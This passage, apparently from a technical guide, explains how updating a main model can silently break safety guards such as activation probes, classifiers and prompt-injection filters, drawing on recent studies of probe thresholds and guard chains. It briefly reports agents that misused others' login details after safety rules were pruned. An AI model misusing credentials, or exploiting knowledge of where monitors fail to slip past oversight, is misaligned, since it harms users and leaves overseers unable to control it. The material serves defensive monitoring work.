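The guard's training data can also limit the damage. Liu and colleagues concluded that guards trained on answers from many models generalised better than those trained on answers from one model or family. Their results support this more clearly without Llama 2, whose low scores may mostly reflect a shortage of violations:

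| Guard | Source of its training answers | F1, all ten models | F1, without Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Varied | 80.0–94.5% | 81.6–94.5% |
| HarmBench classifier (Llama) | Varied | 70.6–100% | 86.2–100% |
| HarmBench classifier (Mistral) | Varied | 80.0–100% | 84.4–100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama models | 60.0–91.2% | 73.8–91.2% |
| Llama Guard | Llama models | 44.4–74.6% | 54.2–74.6% |
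| Aegis-Guard (permissive) | Mistral | 33.3–83.3% | 56.3–83.3% |
| Aegis-Guard (defensive) | Mistral | 31.2–89.3% | 60.3–89.3% |

Without Llama 2, the three guards with varied training data have the narrowest ranges, 13 to 16 points wide, compared with 17 to 29 for the other six. The two HarmBench classifiers had an advantage because their developers had used the same 602 answers as a validation set when training a HarmBench classifier. WildGuard has the narrowest range without that advantage, so it is the best evidence that varied training data helps.

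WildGuard's F1 still varied by about 13 points, and its training data don't cover personal advice. The benefits team trained its own classifier on one main model's answers, so that classifier is more like Aegis-Guard than WildGuard in this respect.

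## What a new main model does to guards that read its internal states

Guards that read text are partly protected when the main model changes, because the new model still writes English sentences about benefits, many of them similar to the old model's. An activation probe instead reads the main model's hidden states, which can change a lot even when the text hardly changes.

This problem mostly affects vendors and operators that host an open model themselves. Suppose the benefits team hosts one and uses a probe to detect personal advice.

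### How a probe computes its score

To build the probe, the team runs labelled texts through the main model and records the hidden state at one layer for each text. It rescales each number in the hidden state by that number's average and spread over the labelled texts. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate violations from acceptable texts using

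score = w · x + b

where x is the rescaled hidden state. Some probes also apply σ, which doesn't change the order of the texts.

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show what an update can do. Suppose the score is 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, and three models process the same text (invented figures):

| Model | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.0 |
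| New model A | (2.5, 2.0) | 2.0 |
| New model B | (2.5, 0.5) | 3.5 |

Model A's hidden state is further from the old one than model B's, but only model B's score has changed. Tsatsos (2026) explains in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that a probe responds only to movement along the direction of w. The size of a change in hidden states is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the probe.

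Scoring a hidden state this way takes very little computation. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so scoring one takes 4,096 multiplications. A separate guard with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion for every token it reads. A few hundred labelled examples can be enough to train a guard that reads hidden states.

### Why a probe fits one set of weights

Each weight in w applies to one position in the hidden state, and its value depends on what the old model stored there. Training a model to produce good text doesn't force it to store the same information in the same position as the previous version. In principle, someone could rotate all of a model's hidden states and adjust its weights to compensate. The model would write the same text, so a text guard would give the same scores, but the probe's scores would be meaningless.

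The averages and spreads used for rescaling, the choice of layer and the threshold also come from the old model. If the new model's hidden states have a different length, the old probe can't run, so the team finds out at once. A model made by training the old one further is riskier because its hidden states usually have the same length. The probe then keeps returning plausible scores, whether or not they still mean the same thing.

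### How well old probes rank texts after an update

Evan Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (June 2026) tested this on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan trained probes for four tasks: detecting harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and requests that a model should refuse. Each task had probes at six layers, with five training samples per layer. Duan then modified the models in up to 12 ways, kept the probes unchanged, and compared their AUROC on the same texts before and after. This gave 2,520 test cells, each a combination of model, task, layer, training sample and modification.

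Some modifications used *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains only small extra matrices, whose output is added to the original model's. An operator can keep these matrices separate or merge them into the weights. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantised model.

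| Modification | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.46% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation | 240 | −0.006 | 3.33% | 0% |
| Activation-aware quantisation | 120 | −0.006 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
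| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantisation aims to keep a model's outputs the same, and in these tests it also left the hidden states similar enough for the old probes to keep working. Separate and merged LoRA caused large falls in almost exactly the same cells, so the damage comes from the change in the model and not from how the software applies it. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells therefore represent only four distinct fine-tunes of each model, and other fine-tunes could easily fall outside the range of 43% to 54%.

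The task also mattered. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for personal-data probes, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusals. These rates include quantisation, which accounted for only 16 of the 768 falls of that size, so the rate for personal-data probes after fine-tuning alone must have been at least 82%.

The personal-data probes were at a disadvantage because they started with the lowest median AUROC (0.85, compared with at least 0.94 for the others) and because some of the fine-tuning specifically changed how the models handled personal data. Duan also suggests that a narrow distinction, such as whether a text contains an actual phone number, is easier to disturb than a broad one like harmfulness. If so, a probe that separates explaining a rule from recommending an action might also be fragile, though Duan didn't test one.

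Nearly all of these probes read users' prompts. In a check of 12 cells, AUROC fell by 0.082 when the probes read answers and by 0.030 when they read prompts. This is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that an output probe will do as well as an input probe.

### The information is still there

Duan trained new probes on the fine-tuned models, and these probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Fine-tuning had therefore moved the information the probes needed without destroying it.

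This makes a repair possible without new labels. The software runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that converts each new hidden state into an approximation of the old one. The old probe then computes

score = w · (A x) + b

In a separate grid of 216 cells, 105 needed no repair, and this *realignment* repaired the other 111. Duan used a fairly lenient standard, counting a cell as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. But probes for harmful requests ended at 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before fine-tuning, and personal-data probes at 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855. Realignment failed when Duan shuffled the pairs of hidden states, so it depends on each pair coming from the same text.

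Duan also trained a statistical model to predict which probes would fail, using only facts available before testing the modified model. It ranked probes by risk better than simple averages did for kinds of modification it had not seen, but only slightly better for a main model it had not seen. An operator could use such predictions to decide which probes to check first, but would still need to check the rest.

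### Larger updates can do less damage

Larger updates, such as the training that turns a base model into a chatbot, don't always damage probes more than LoRA does. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which haven't yet learned to follow instructions, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. These were the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model.

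The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A turn of this size does limited harm because a direction that turns by an angle θ keeps a fraction cos θ of its length along the old direction, which is 87% for a turn of 30°. On the DeepSeek models, rotation alone would have left the probes with 82% to 86% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, but they kept 88% to 98%.

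This result conflicts less with Duan's than it first appears to. Duan's refusal probes also used XSTest, and at most 12% of them can have lost much performance after fine-tuning. Tsatsos did not test anything like the personal-data task. The two studies also chose layers differently and read different parts of the prompt, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

### Ranking and operating point

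Duan and Tsatsos judged probes mainly by AUROC, which ignores the threshold. Suppose a probe with a threshold of 2.0 scores five acceptable answers and three violations (invented figures):

| | Old model | Every score rises by 0.8 | Every score falls by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | −1.0, 0.2, 0.9, 1.4, 1.7 | −0.2, 1.0, 1.7, 2.2, 2.5 | −1.8, −0.6, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 |
| Violations | 1.6, 2.4, 3.1 | 2.4, 3.2, 3.9 | 0.8, 1.6, 2.3 |
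| Acceptable answers flagged | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Violations flagged | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

In every column, the violation scores higher in 14 of the 15 possible pairs of a violation and an acceptable answer, so all three versions would pass an AUROC test. But the probe flags two acceptable answers after the rise and misses two of the three violations after the fall.

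### Sixteen public updates with a frozen threshold

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, chose the best layer for each model, and set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the model with a related public one and kept the probe and threshold. A probe counted as failed if its false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two sets of prompts, making 18 tests.

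The worst case was the update from the base version of Mistral-7B v0.1 to its chat version. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.911. That fall of 0.0058 was the largest change in AUROC in any of the 18 cells, and all of these probes still worked by Duan's criteria.

In the first phase, which mostly replaced base models with their chat versions, 8 of 9 cells failed, all by flagging too much. The second phase replaced chat models with newer ones or moved from one stage of a model's training to the next, and 3 of 9 cells failed. Shire and Kim warn against attributing the difference to the kind of update. All the models in the first phase received raw text, while the chat models in the second received text in their usual chat format. The phases also differed in their prompts and in how the researchers chose the updates.

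For an operator, the second phase is more realistic, because a live chatbot normally moves from one chat model to another and uses the normal format. Four of its updates were replacements of this kind:

| Replacement | False-positive rate multiplied by | Recall, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
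| Llama 3 8B Instruct → Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct → Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 1.0 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Phi-3-mini → Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |

Two of the four probes failed, one by flagging too much and the other by flagging too little. Four updates are too few to estimate how common such failures are, and the Llama result was close to the cut-off. The results also depend on how the probe reads a prompt. These probes averaged the hidden states over the user's message. When Shire and Kim used only the last position of the formatted prompt and chose the layers again, the Llama and Qwen probes both failed by flagging too little.

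Even a probe that passes can have trouble with difficult cases. After the Phi update, the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words, 2.2 times as often as before, although the rate at which it flagged ordinary benign prompts barely changed. The benefits team would need a separate test for acceptable answers that look like advice.

### What this would mean for the benefits assistant

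The next table applies the measured rates for both Mistral updates to the invented service, which has 9,950 acceptable answers and 50 violations a day. The rates come from users' prompts, so the table shows only the scale of the problem:

| | Good answers flagged | Violations caught | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update from base to chat model | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| After it | 1,504 | 40 | 10 |
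| Before the update from v0.1 to v0.2 | 100 | 37 | 13 |
| After it | 5 or 6 | 18 | 32 |

The team would notice the first failure within hours, because the rewriter would receive about 1,540 answers a day instead of 120. Recall would double, but only about 3% of the flagged answers would break the policy.

The failure after the v0.2 update would be much easier to miss. The violations reaching users more than double, but the number of flagged answers falls from about 137 a day to 24, which the team could take as a sign that the new model follows the policy better.

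### Why the two tests disagree

Shire and Kim found that changes in the average and spread of benign prompts' scores after an update explained most of the failures. A calculation based on both changes came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in the false-positive rate in about 90% of 63 tests from the second phase. Using only the change in the average, it came that close in 73%.

A low false-positive rate is sensitive to such changes because the threshold lies far in the tail of the benign scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. Moving the average up by 1.3 standard deviations raises the rate to about 15%. If the scores of harmful prompts rise by a similar amount, the guard still ranks harmful prompts above benign ones about as well as before.

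A short update can throw off a probe's false-positive rate more than a longer one. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model for 25, 100 or 400 steps, using either general instructions or safety examples. With both kinds of data, the false-positive rate was furthest from its target after 25 steps. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the error was more than five times as large after safety training as after general training. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but an operator can't assume that a probe will still work after an update just because the vendor calls it a minor safety fix.

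The disagreement also affects what counts as a repair. When Shire and Kim applied realignment to their own probes, AUROC stayed high, but one version of the method left the false-positive rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 18 cells. A version that could only rotate or reflect the hidden states left it that far off in 10 of the 18. Duan's 111 repairs therefore show that realignment restores the ranking, but an operator still has to check the threshold and can reset it using texts known to be acceptable.

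The studies still disagree about how much fine-tuning affects the ranking itself. Duan found large falls in AUROC, while Shire and Kim found almost none in their 18 cells. Duan included all six layers, but Shire and Kim picked the best one in advance and used far more training prompts. Either choice could make a probe more stable, but Shire and Kim say they can't explain the difference from their data.

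### A simulation with much worse results

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, reported a much worse failure, but they simulated the changes in hidden states rather than testing a real model update. They took hidden states from two Qwen models, scaled each to a length of 1, and trained classifiers to recognise toxic comments from them. They then added random noise to the hidden states, rescaled them, and ran the same classifiers again.

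AUROC fell from 85–90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The classifiers' average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and they made 72% of their errors with a confidence above 0.8, so an operator who watched only average confidence could miss a complete failure.

This happened at a noise level of 0.02, which the paper describes as a drift of about 1°. That is correct if the software adds a single vector of length 0.02. But if it adds noise of that size to each of 896 numbers, the total length is about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, which turns the hidden state by about 31°. Random noise also moves every text in a different direction, while a model update may move similar texts together and so preserve much of the ranking.

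Sahoo and colleagues report similar falls when they moved every hidden state in the same direction. This result is hard to explain, because adding the same small vector to every hidden state changes all the scores by nearly the same amount, so their ranking should barely change. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently from their simulation. AUROC stayed far above chance in the tests of real updates by Tsatsos and by Shire and Kim, and even after Duan's fine-tuning it fell below 0.70 in only about 14% of cells.

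### Probes that are easier to move

Some probes depend less on one model's arrangement of its hidden states. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, compare each text with several hundred fixed texts, called anchors. For a text with hidden state x and an anchor with hidden state a, the probe's input is the angle

arccos(x · a / (|x| |a|))

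with one angle for each anchor. If an update rotates all the hidden states together, these angles don't change. The method joins the hidden states from all layers before computing the angles, so it also works on models of different sizes. To move the probe to a new model, the operator only has to run the anchors through that model once, without labelling anything.

Bakker and Louizos tested this on answers as well as prompts. For answers to BeaverTails prompts, an ordinary probe had an AUROC of 96.5% on the model it was trained on, and an anchored probe had 94.9%. When anchored probes were moved to a different model, they averaged 86.4%, even though the models came from several developers. On ToxicChat, the corresponding figures were 88.6%, 87.5% and 83.6%. Llama Guard 3 supplied the labels, so these results measure agreement with that guard. Anchored probes also lost less performance than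 ordinary ones when the same model was updated, but transfer between models was weak on some tasks. A good AUROC also doesn't show that the old threshold still works.

Another option is to make the probe so easy to build that the operator can rebuild it after every update. Sadhu and colleagues set w to the difference between the average hidden states of compliant and violating texts, instead of using logistic regression. After fine-tuning, they rebuilt this probe from ten new labelled pairs, and its AUROC stayed within 0.007 of the value on the original model. However, choosing the layer and threshold takes further labelled examples. When they moved a probe between subject areas instead of models, the direction was often still useful, but a fixed threshold led to false-positive rates of 77% to 94%.

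## How one change spreads through a chain of models

A small shift in a guard's behaviour has a small effect when the guard works alone, but in a chain it also changes what the next model receives. The benefits assistant's rewriter receives only the answers that a guard flags, and the re-check receives only what the rewriter produces. Either can therefore start to fail after an upgrade even if nobody has changed it.

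### Models that correct other models

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) describes this problem, drawing on the experience of Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google. Suppose a team has a model for one task and needs a model for a slightly different one. A quick solution is to train a second model that takes the first one's output and learns a small correction. But the correction depends on the first model's errors. For example, if the first model underestimates every delivery time by 10 minutes, the second model learns to add 10 minutes. When someone fixes the first model, the final estimates become 10 minutes too long.

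Teams can also stack corrections by training a third model to adjust the second. Sculley and colleagues call this a *correction cascade* and warn that it can end in an "improvement deadlock", where making any single model more accurate makes the whole system worse. They reported engineering experience and gave no measurements, so the paper doesn't show how often this happens.

A rewriter is a correction of this kind. Suppose the old main model usually put its advice in the first sentence, and the team tuned the rewriter on those answers. It repairs 85% of violations in the first sentence but only 30% of those further down. The new main model gives advice less often, but usually at the end (all figures invented):

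| | Old main model | New main model |
|---|---|---|
| Violations a day | 50 | 30 |
| Violations the classifier flags (90%) | 45 | 27 |
| Share with the advice in the first sentence | 90% | 30% |
| Violations the rewriter repairs | 36 | 13 |
| Violations the rewriter leaves in | 9 | 14 |

If the re-check catches half of the failed rewrites, users see about 10 bad answers a day with either model, counting those the classifier missed. The new main model breaks the policy 40% less often, but the rewriter cancels out the improvement.

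A rewriter trained on several models' answers, like the one Ji and colleagues built, should depend less on any one model's habits.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) documented a similar effect in a real system that captioned photos. A detector listed words for the objects in the photo, a language model with no access to the photo turned those words into 500 possible captions, and a third model picked the best one. For a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed "computer".

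Correcting the list made the caption worse. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021), which retells the example, gives the new caption as "a person wearing glasses holding a teddy bear sitting on top of a keyboard", but there was no person in the photo. The language model rated a bear in glasses as unlikely, so its caption put the glasses on a person.

Such cases were exceptions. Nushi and colleagues had crowdworkers correct each component's output for 1,000 photos, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected version. On average, correcting the detector improved the captions by 18%, correcting the language model improved them by 3%, and correcting the final selection improved them by 27%. Fixing one part of a chain usually helps, but an average gain can hide individual answers that got worse.

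### When retraining doesn't help

Nobody retrained the later models in the caption experiment, but *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that retraining may not solve the problem. The paper defines a *self-defeating improvement* as an update that makes one model better on its own test but makes a model that uses its output worse, even after developers retrain that second model.

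In one of their constructed examples, a final model sees only the verdicts of two classifiers, u and v. An update then makes u more accurate but also makes it identical to v. The table below restates the example in terms of guards, with invented numbers for 100 answers:

| Answers | Correct verdict | Old u | New u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 30 | Pass | Flag | Pass | Pass |
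| 10 | Pass | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| 20 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Suppose two classifiers, u and v, check 100 answers, 40 of which are real violations, and a final model flags an answer only when both classifiers do. The old u is right on 70 answers and v on 90, but they never wrongly flag the same answer, so the final model is right on all 100. The new u is right on 90 answers, but it wrongly flags the same 10 as v, so the final model is now right on only 90. Retraining the final model can't fix these errors, because it receives the same two flags for those 10 answers as for the 40 real violations. An operator could cause this by moving both guards to the same newer base model.

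Wu and colleagues separate the possible causes by splitting up the final model's error. Let E* be the lowest error that any system could achieve and E₁ the lowest for any model that has to work from the upstream output. E₂ is the lowest for the type of model the team uses, and E is the error of the model it actually trained. Then

E − E* = (E₁ − E*) + (E₂ − E₁) + (E − E₂)

An update is self-defeating if it raises at least one of these differences by more than the others fall. On the benefits assistant, the causes might look like this:

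| Difference that grows | Cause | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| E₁ − E* | The upstream output no longer contains something the next model needs | A new classifier detects advice better but no longer separates recommendations from eligibility statements |
| E₂ − E₁ | The next model is too simple to use the better output | The classifier returns several categories with scores, but the router can read only one |
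| E − E₂ | The next model has too little training data | The new output calls for a more complex rewriter, and the team has only 200 examples |

The example with u and v belongs in the first row, because the final model loses the information that the old u supplied.

Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a type of system used in self-driving cars. One model estimates distances from a pair of cameras, and others use its estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. A new version of the distance model lowered test error from 1.28 to 1.21. But after the detectors were retrained, one car detector's average precision, a measure of detection quality, fell from 39.9 to 38.8, and one pedestrian detector's fell from 34.4 to 27.6.

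Car detection got worse because the new distance model was better at close range but worse far away, where most of the cars were. Pedestrian detection got worse even though the test covered only people within 20 metres, because the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier. When the researchers removed distant pedestrians from the training data, the new distance model raised precision from 30.5 to 34.2. All the detectors did much better with perfect distance data, so the trouble came from an update that improved average accuracy while reducing accuracy that another model needed.

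### One update, traced through the service

Suppose a claimant gives her account number and asks when a payment will arrive. The policy forbids repeating the number. The old main model wrote it as 4417 2203, but the new one puts the last four digits in bold, which chatbots mark with asterisks. The personal-data rule therefore receives `4417 **2203**`, and its pattern, `\b\d{4} ?\d{4}\b`, allows only a space between the two groups. The rest of the chain might respond as follows (invented examples and scores):

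| Stage | Old main model | New main model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "The payment will reach account 4417 2203 within three working days." | "You should see the payment in account 4417 **2203** within three working days." |
| Rule | Finds an account number | Finds nothing |
| Classifier | 0.08, acceptable | 0.66, "personal advice" |
| Router | Remove identifying details | Explain the rules without recommending a choice |
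| Rewriter | "The payment will reach your account within three working days." | "Payments usually reach account 4417 2203 within three working days." |
| Re-check | Passes | Blocks, because the rule finds an account number |

The software tries one more rewrite with the same instruction and gets a similar result, so it sends the claimant the standard message instead of a harmless answer that needed only a small edit. As with a missed policy update, the rewriter appears to be at fault in the log, although the problem began with the rule and the classifier.

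The re-check blocked the text, and so withheld a useful answer, only because the rewriter had removed the bold type, an otherwise harmless formatting change. If the rewriter had kept the bold type, the pattern would have missed the number again and the claimant would have received it, which would have broken the policy.

Small losses at each stage can add up. If four stages must all succeed and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds

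0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

of the time. At 90% each, the figure is 66%. If an upgrade lowers each stage from 98% to 95%, the chain's failure rate more than doubles, from 8% to 19%, although no single stage looks much worse.

This calculation assumes that the stages fail independently. Four 95% stages could all succeed anywhere from 80% to 95% of the time, depending on how much their failures overlap.

The stages' errors aren't independent in the traced example, where the router picked the wrong instruction because the classifier gave it the wrong category. The team can avoid assuming independence by measuring each stage's success rate only on answers that the earlier stages handled correctly, then multiplying those rates. The result still leaves out answers that a later stage corrects after an earlier one fails.

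### Changing one guard in a working chain

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, measured what happens when one part of a real guard chain changes. Their system, BARBICAN, checks text before it reaches an AI agent's tools. It looks for prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in the text to hijack the agent. Patterns and a similarity score decide most cases, a small classifier judges the borderline ones, and the system blocks anything still unresolved. They tested it on 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks.

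The small classifier had been running with a wrong setting that garbled its input. Correcting the setting raised its AUROC from 0.39 to 0.86, but the whole system's recall fell from 80.7% to 80.3%, with no change in false positives. About 97% of the prompts that reached this classifier were attacks. The repaired version labelled more of these prompts benign, and 93% of its benign labels were wrong. Strict release rules still blocked most of the prompts it labelled benign, but the system let 53 attacks through at this stage instead of 12.

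The researchers then replaced one or both of the models in the chain with Prompt Guard 2, a much stronger public classifier:

| Where they used Prompt Guard 2 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 80.7% | 4.2% |
| In place of the small classifier | 80.7% | 4.2% |
| In place of the similarity score | 81.3% | 3.7% |
| Both | 75.9% | 3.7% |

Each replacement was harmless or helpful alone, so a team that tested them separately would have approved both, but together they lowered recall by almost 5 points. The new similarity scores enabled a release rule that had never let anything through in the original system. The second copy of Prompt Guard 2 then triggered this rule 735 times by labelling prompts benign.

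A guard can also get worse just because an earlier stage sends it a different mix of texts. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş simulated a cascade in which Prompt Guard 2 sent borderline prompts to a small version of Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 helped when about half of those prompts were attacks. Once the share of attacks passed a point between 74% and 88%, depending on the release rules, Llama Guard 3 did worse at its usual threshold than a program that gave every prompt the same verdict.

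The mix of answers reaching the rewriter can also shift the other way, when the first stage starts flagging too many acceptable answers, as most of Shire and Kim's failed probes did after a model update. A rewriter tuned mainly on violations would then receive mostly acceptable answers.

Replacing a judge can also disrupt the next stage if the new judge gives most items the same score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a test that used an LLM to select the best 30% of a set of proposals. When the researchers replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 and kept the prompts and threshold the same, 59% of the selection changed. The new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. A router that sent medium-scoring proposals to a rewriter and high-scoring ones to a person would treat nearly all of them the same way.

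A software update also damaged a filter in BARBICAN by introducing a wrong setting, though it was an input filter in a research system. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş re-ran old versions, the one that introduced the setting blocked 64.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 43.2% for the version before it. After the developers cleaned up a separate memory of known attacks, the rate fell to 4.2%, and the wrong setting, though still in place, hardly affected the results.

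These figures come from one system, and its developers generated about four-fifths of the test prompts. On attacks from independent collections, the unmodified system's recall was only 31.2%. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the interactions between the stages.

### Damage that stays hidden until the model changes

When guards overlap, removing one may have no visible effect because another still catches the same violations. Liu and Long (2026) studied this in *Masked Erosion* with AI agents that follow written safety rules and edit their own instructions. In one test, four overlapping rules discouraged an agent from using another person's login details. Software proposed deleting rules one at a time and kept each deletion only if the agent then did better on a batch of tasks.

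In one run, the software also checked every batch for new harm and still accepted three deletions. Afterwards, the agent misused login details in 2.5% of test runs, up from none. Given the shortened instructions, a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, misused login details in 57.5% of runs, while two stronger models did so in at most 5% of runs.

Part of that rise comes from the weaker model, since no single rule was enough to protect it. The rules were also prompt text, not separate guards. But the same thing could easily happen to the benefits assistant. Suppose the LLM judge in the re-check catches nothing for six months that the classifier misses, so the team removes it to save money. If the next main model words its advice in a way the classifier doesn't recognise, the judge would have been the only guard able to catch it.

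### What 150 incidents show

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) covers failures in systems built from several AI components. It draws on 150 incident reports, 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymous companies. Each incident had a documented cause and had either affected users or alerted on-call staff.

In 34% of the incidents, a failure in one component grew as it passed through others. In 51%, the system kept producing wrong output while all its health checks passed. Staff took an average of 4.2 days to notice these failures, compared with 12 minutes for a crash.

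One company's scheduled job changed the model that indexed its documents but not the matching model that processed users' questions. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search step still returned the usual number of documents, so the main model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant text for nine days, until a user complained.

Paul and Nandy then built a test system with six components and injected 23 kinds of fault, running each scenario 100 times with and without each protective measure. Without protection, a failure reached 3.8 components on average. A *circuit breaker*, which stops using a component after repeated errors and substitutes a fallback response, reduced that average to 0.4. Isolating the components cut the share of simultaneous requests affected by a fault from 78% to 28%.

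However, "isolation" here means giving each component its own memory, network connections and request limits. This stops a slow component from using up resources that the others need, but it doesn't stop a classifier from passing a wrong category to a router. For guard chains, the circuit breaker is more relevant, provided it measures quality as well as technical errors. A breaker that counted only crashes and timeouts would never trip on the traced update.

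The most relevant measure is probably the *output quality gate*, a check between two components that looks for signs of bad content. It caught 73% of silent failures. A gate on the benefits assistant could compare each category's share of answers with the previous week's, and alert the team if the share labelled "personal data" suddenly fell and the share labelled "personal advice" rose.

The 34% figure is weak evidence of how often a guard chain will fail. The incidents Paul and Nandy describe in detail involve search, tools and retries, not output filters. Their collection also leaves out failures that a later component absorbed before anyone noticed, so it probably overstates how often errors spread. The fault tests used one system, and the same researchers chose both the faults and the remedies.

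At least one of the incident accounts is also doubtful. According to that account, results were lost because a confidence threshold changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between two programs. Those are the same number in the standard format that most software uses, so the explanation must be incomplete.

### Is a long chain always brittle?

Guards that run in parallel avoid some of these problems. If the personal-data rule, the classifier and a tone judge all read the original answer, an account number that the rule misses doesn't affect the other two. But all three still read the new main model's text, so one upgrade can weaken them all at once. A model swap therefore resembles what engineers call a common-cause failure, a comparison that So and colleagues make.

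The number of stages matters less than how reliably each one handles its input. If stages fail independently, six that each succeed 99% of the time give 94% overall, while two that each succeed 90% of the time give 81%. In the traced example, the team could have prevented the failure by adding a stage that removed bold type and other formatting before any guard read the answer. This would have made the chain longer but less sensitive to the main model's style.

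Such a stage gives the guards a more stable *interface*, the form in which one component passes information to the next. Wu and colleagues suggest tightening the interfaces between models, for example by calibrating a classifier so that a score of 0.8 always means the same thing. Sculley and colleagues suggest that dependent components keep using a frozen version of a model's output until the team has checked the new version. Freezing the output works for a guard classifier but not for the main model, whose new answers are the purpose of the upgrade.

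Changes to a component's declared interface are among the easiest to detect. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested a screening system for component updates, with robots as its case study. The system caught 18 of 24 faulty updates and accepted all 18 sound ones. It was most reliable at catching changes in data formats and requests for wider permissions, because those appear in a component's written specification. The six faulty updates it missed scored close to the acceptance threshold.

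Even when the format stays stable, the meaning can change. In 22% of Paul and Nandy's incidents, the output had the right structure but the wrong content. In the traced update, "personal advice" was a valid category but the wrong one, and the router could not detect the error.

None of these studies replaces the main model in a system with a full chain of trained guards. *From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) comes closest. It describes an assistant that writes briefings on Korean companies. Ordinary code chooses the facts, adds the source links and checks the result for investment recommendations and leaked internal data. The main model only writes the text. If its output doesn't fit the required structure, the code fills in a template instead.

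They ran 30 questions three times on each of three models, with the same checks throughout:

| Main model | Runs that needed the template | Runs that failed at least one check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 of 90 | 13 of 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 of 90 | 28 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 90 | 31 of 90 |

The checks on links, leaks and recommendations passed in all 270 runs, partly because the code itself supplies items such as the links. The remaining failures were in parts the main model wrote, such as the answer's structure and its references to the selected facts.

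The result suggests that fixed rules with a strict interface can keep working when the model changes. It doesn't show that a classifier, a rewriter and a re-check would too, because these have to interpret the new model's wording. Even with fixed rules, an operator that switched from GPT-4.1 mini to Gemini 2.5 Flash would have seen the share of template answers rise from 1% to 21%, while every safety check still passed.

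## Testing and repairing the guards at an update

The team behind the benefits assistant can find most of these failures before a claimant sees them, provided it tests the guards on the new model's answers. The steps, in order, are:

1. Pin the current version. Vendors often offer a dated version of a model as well as a general name that always points to the newest one. The team uses dated names for both the old and the new model, and records the prompts, search index, guards and thresholds that go with each.
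2. Generate new answers. The new model answers a stored set of questions with the same instructions and retrieved guidance that the old one had.
3. Label a sample. People mark which new answers break the policy, without seeing the guards' scores.
4. Run each guard alone on the new answers, then run the whole chain.
5. Compare the decisions with the old version's, question by question.
6. Repair the guards that got worse, then repeat steps 4 and 5.
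7. Release the new version to a small share of claimants, then to more.
8. Keep the old version ready until the new one has run for some weeks without trouble.

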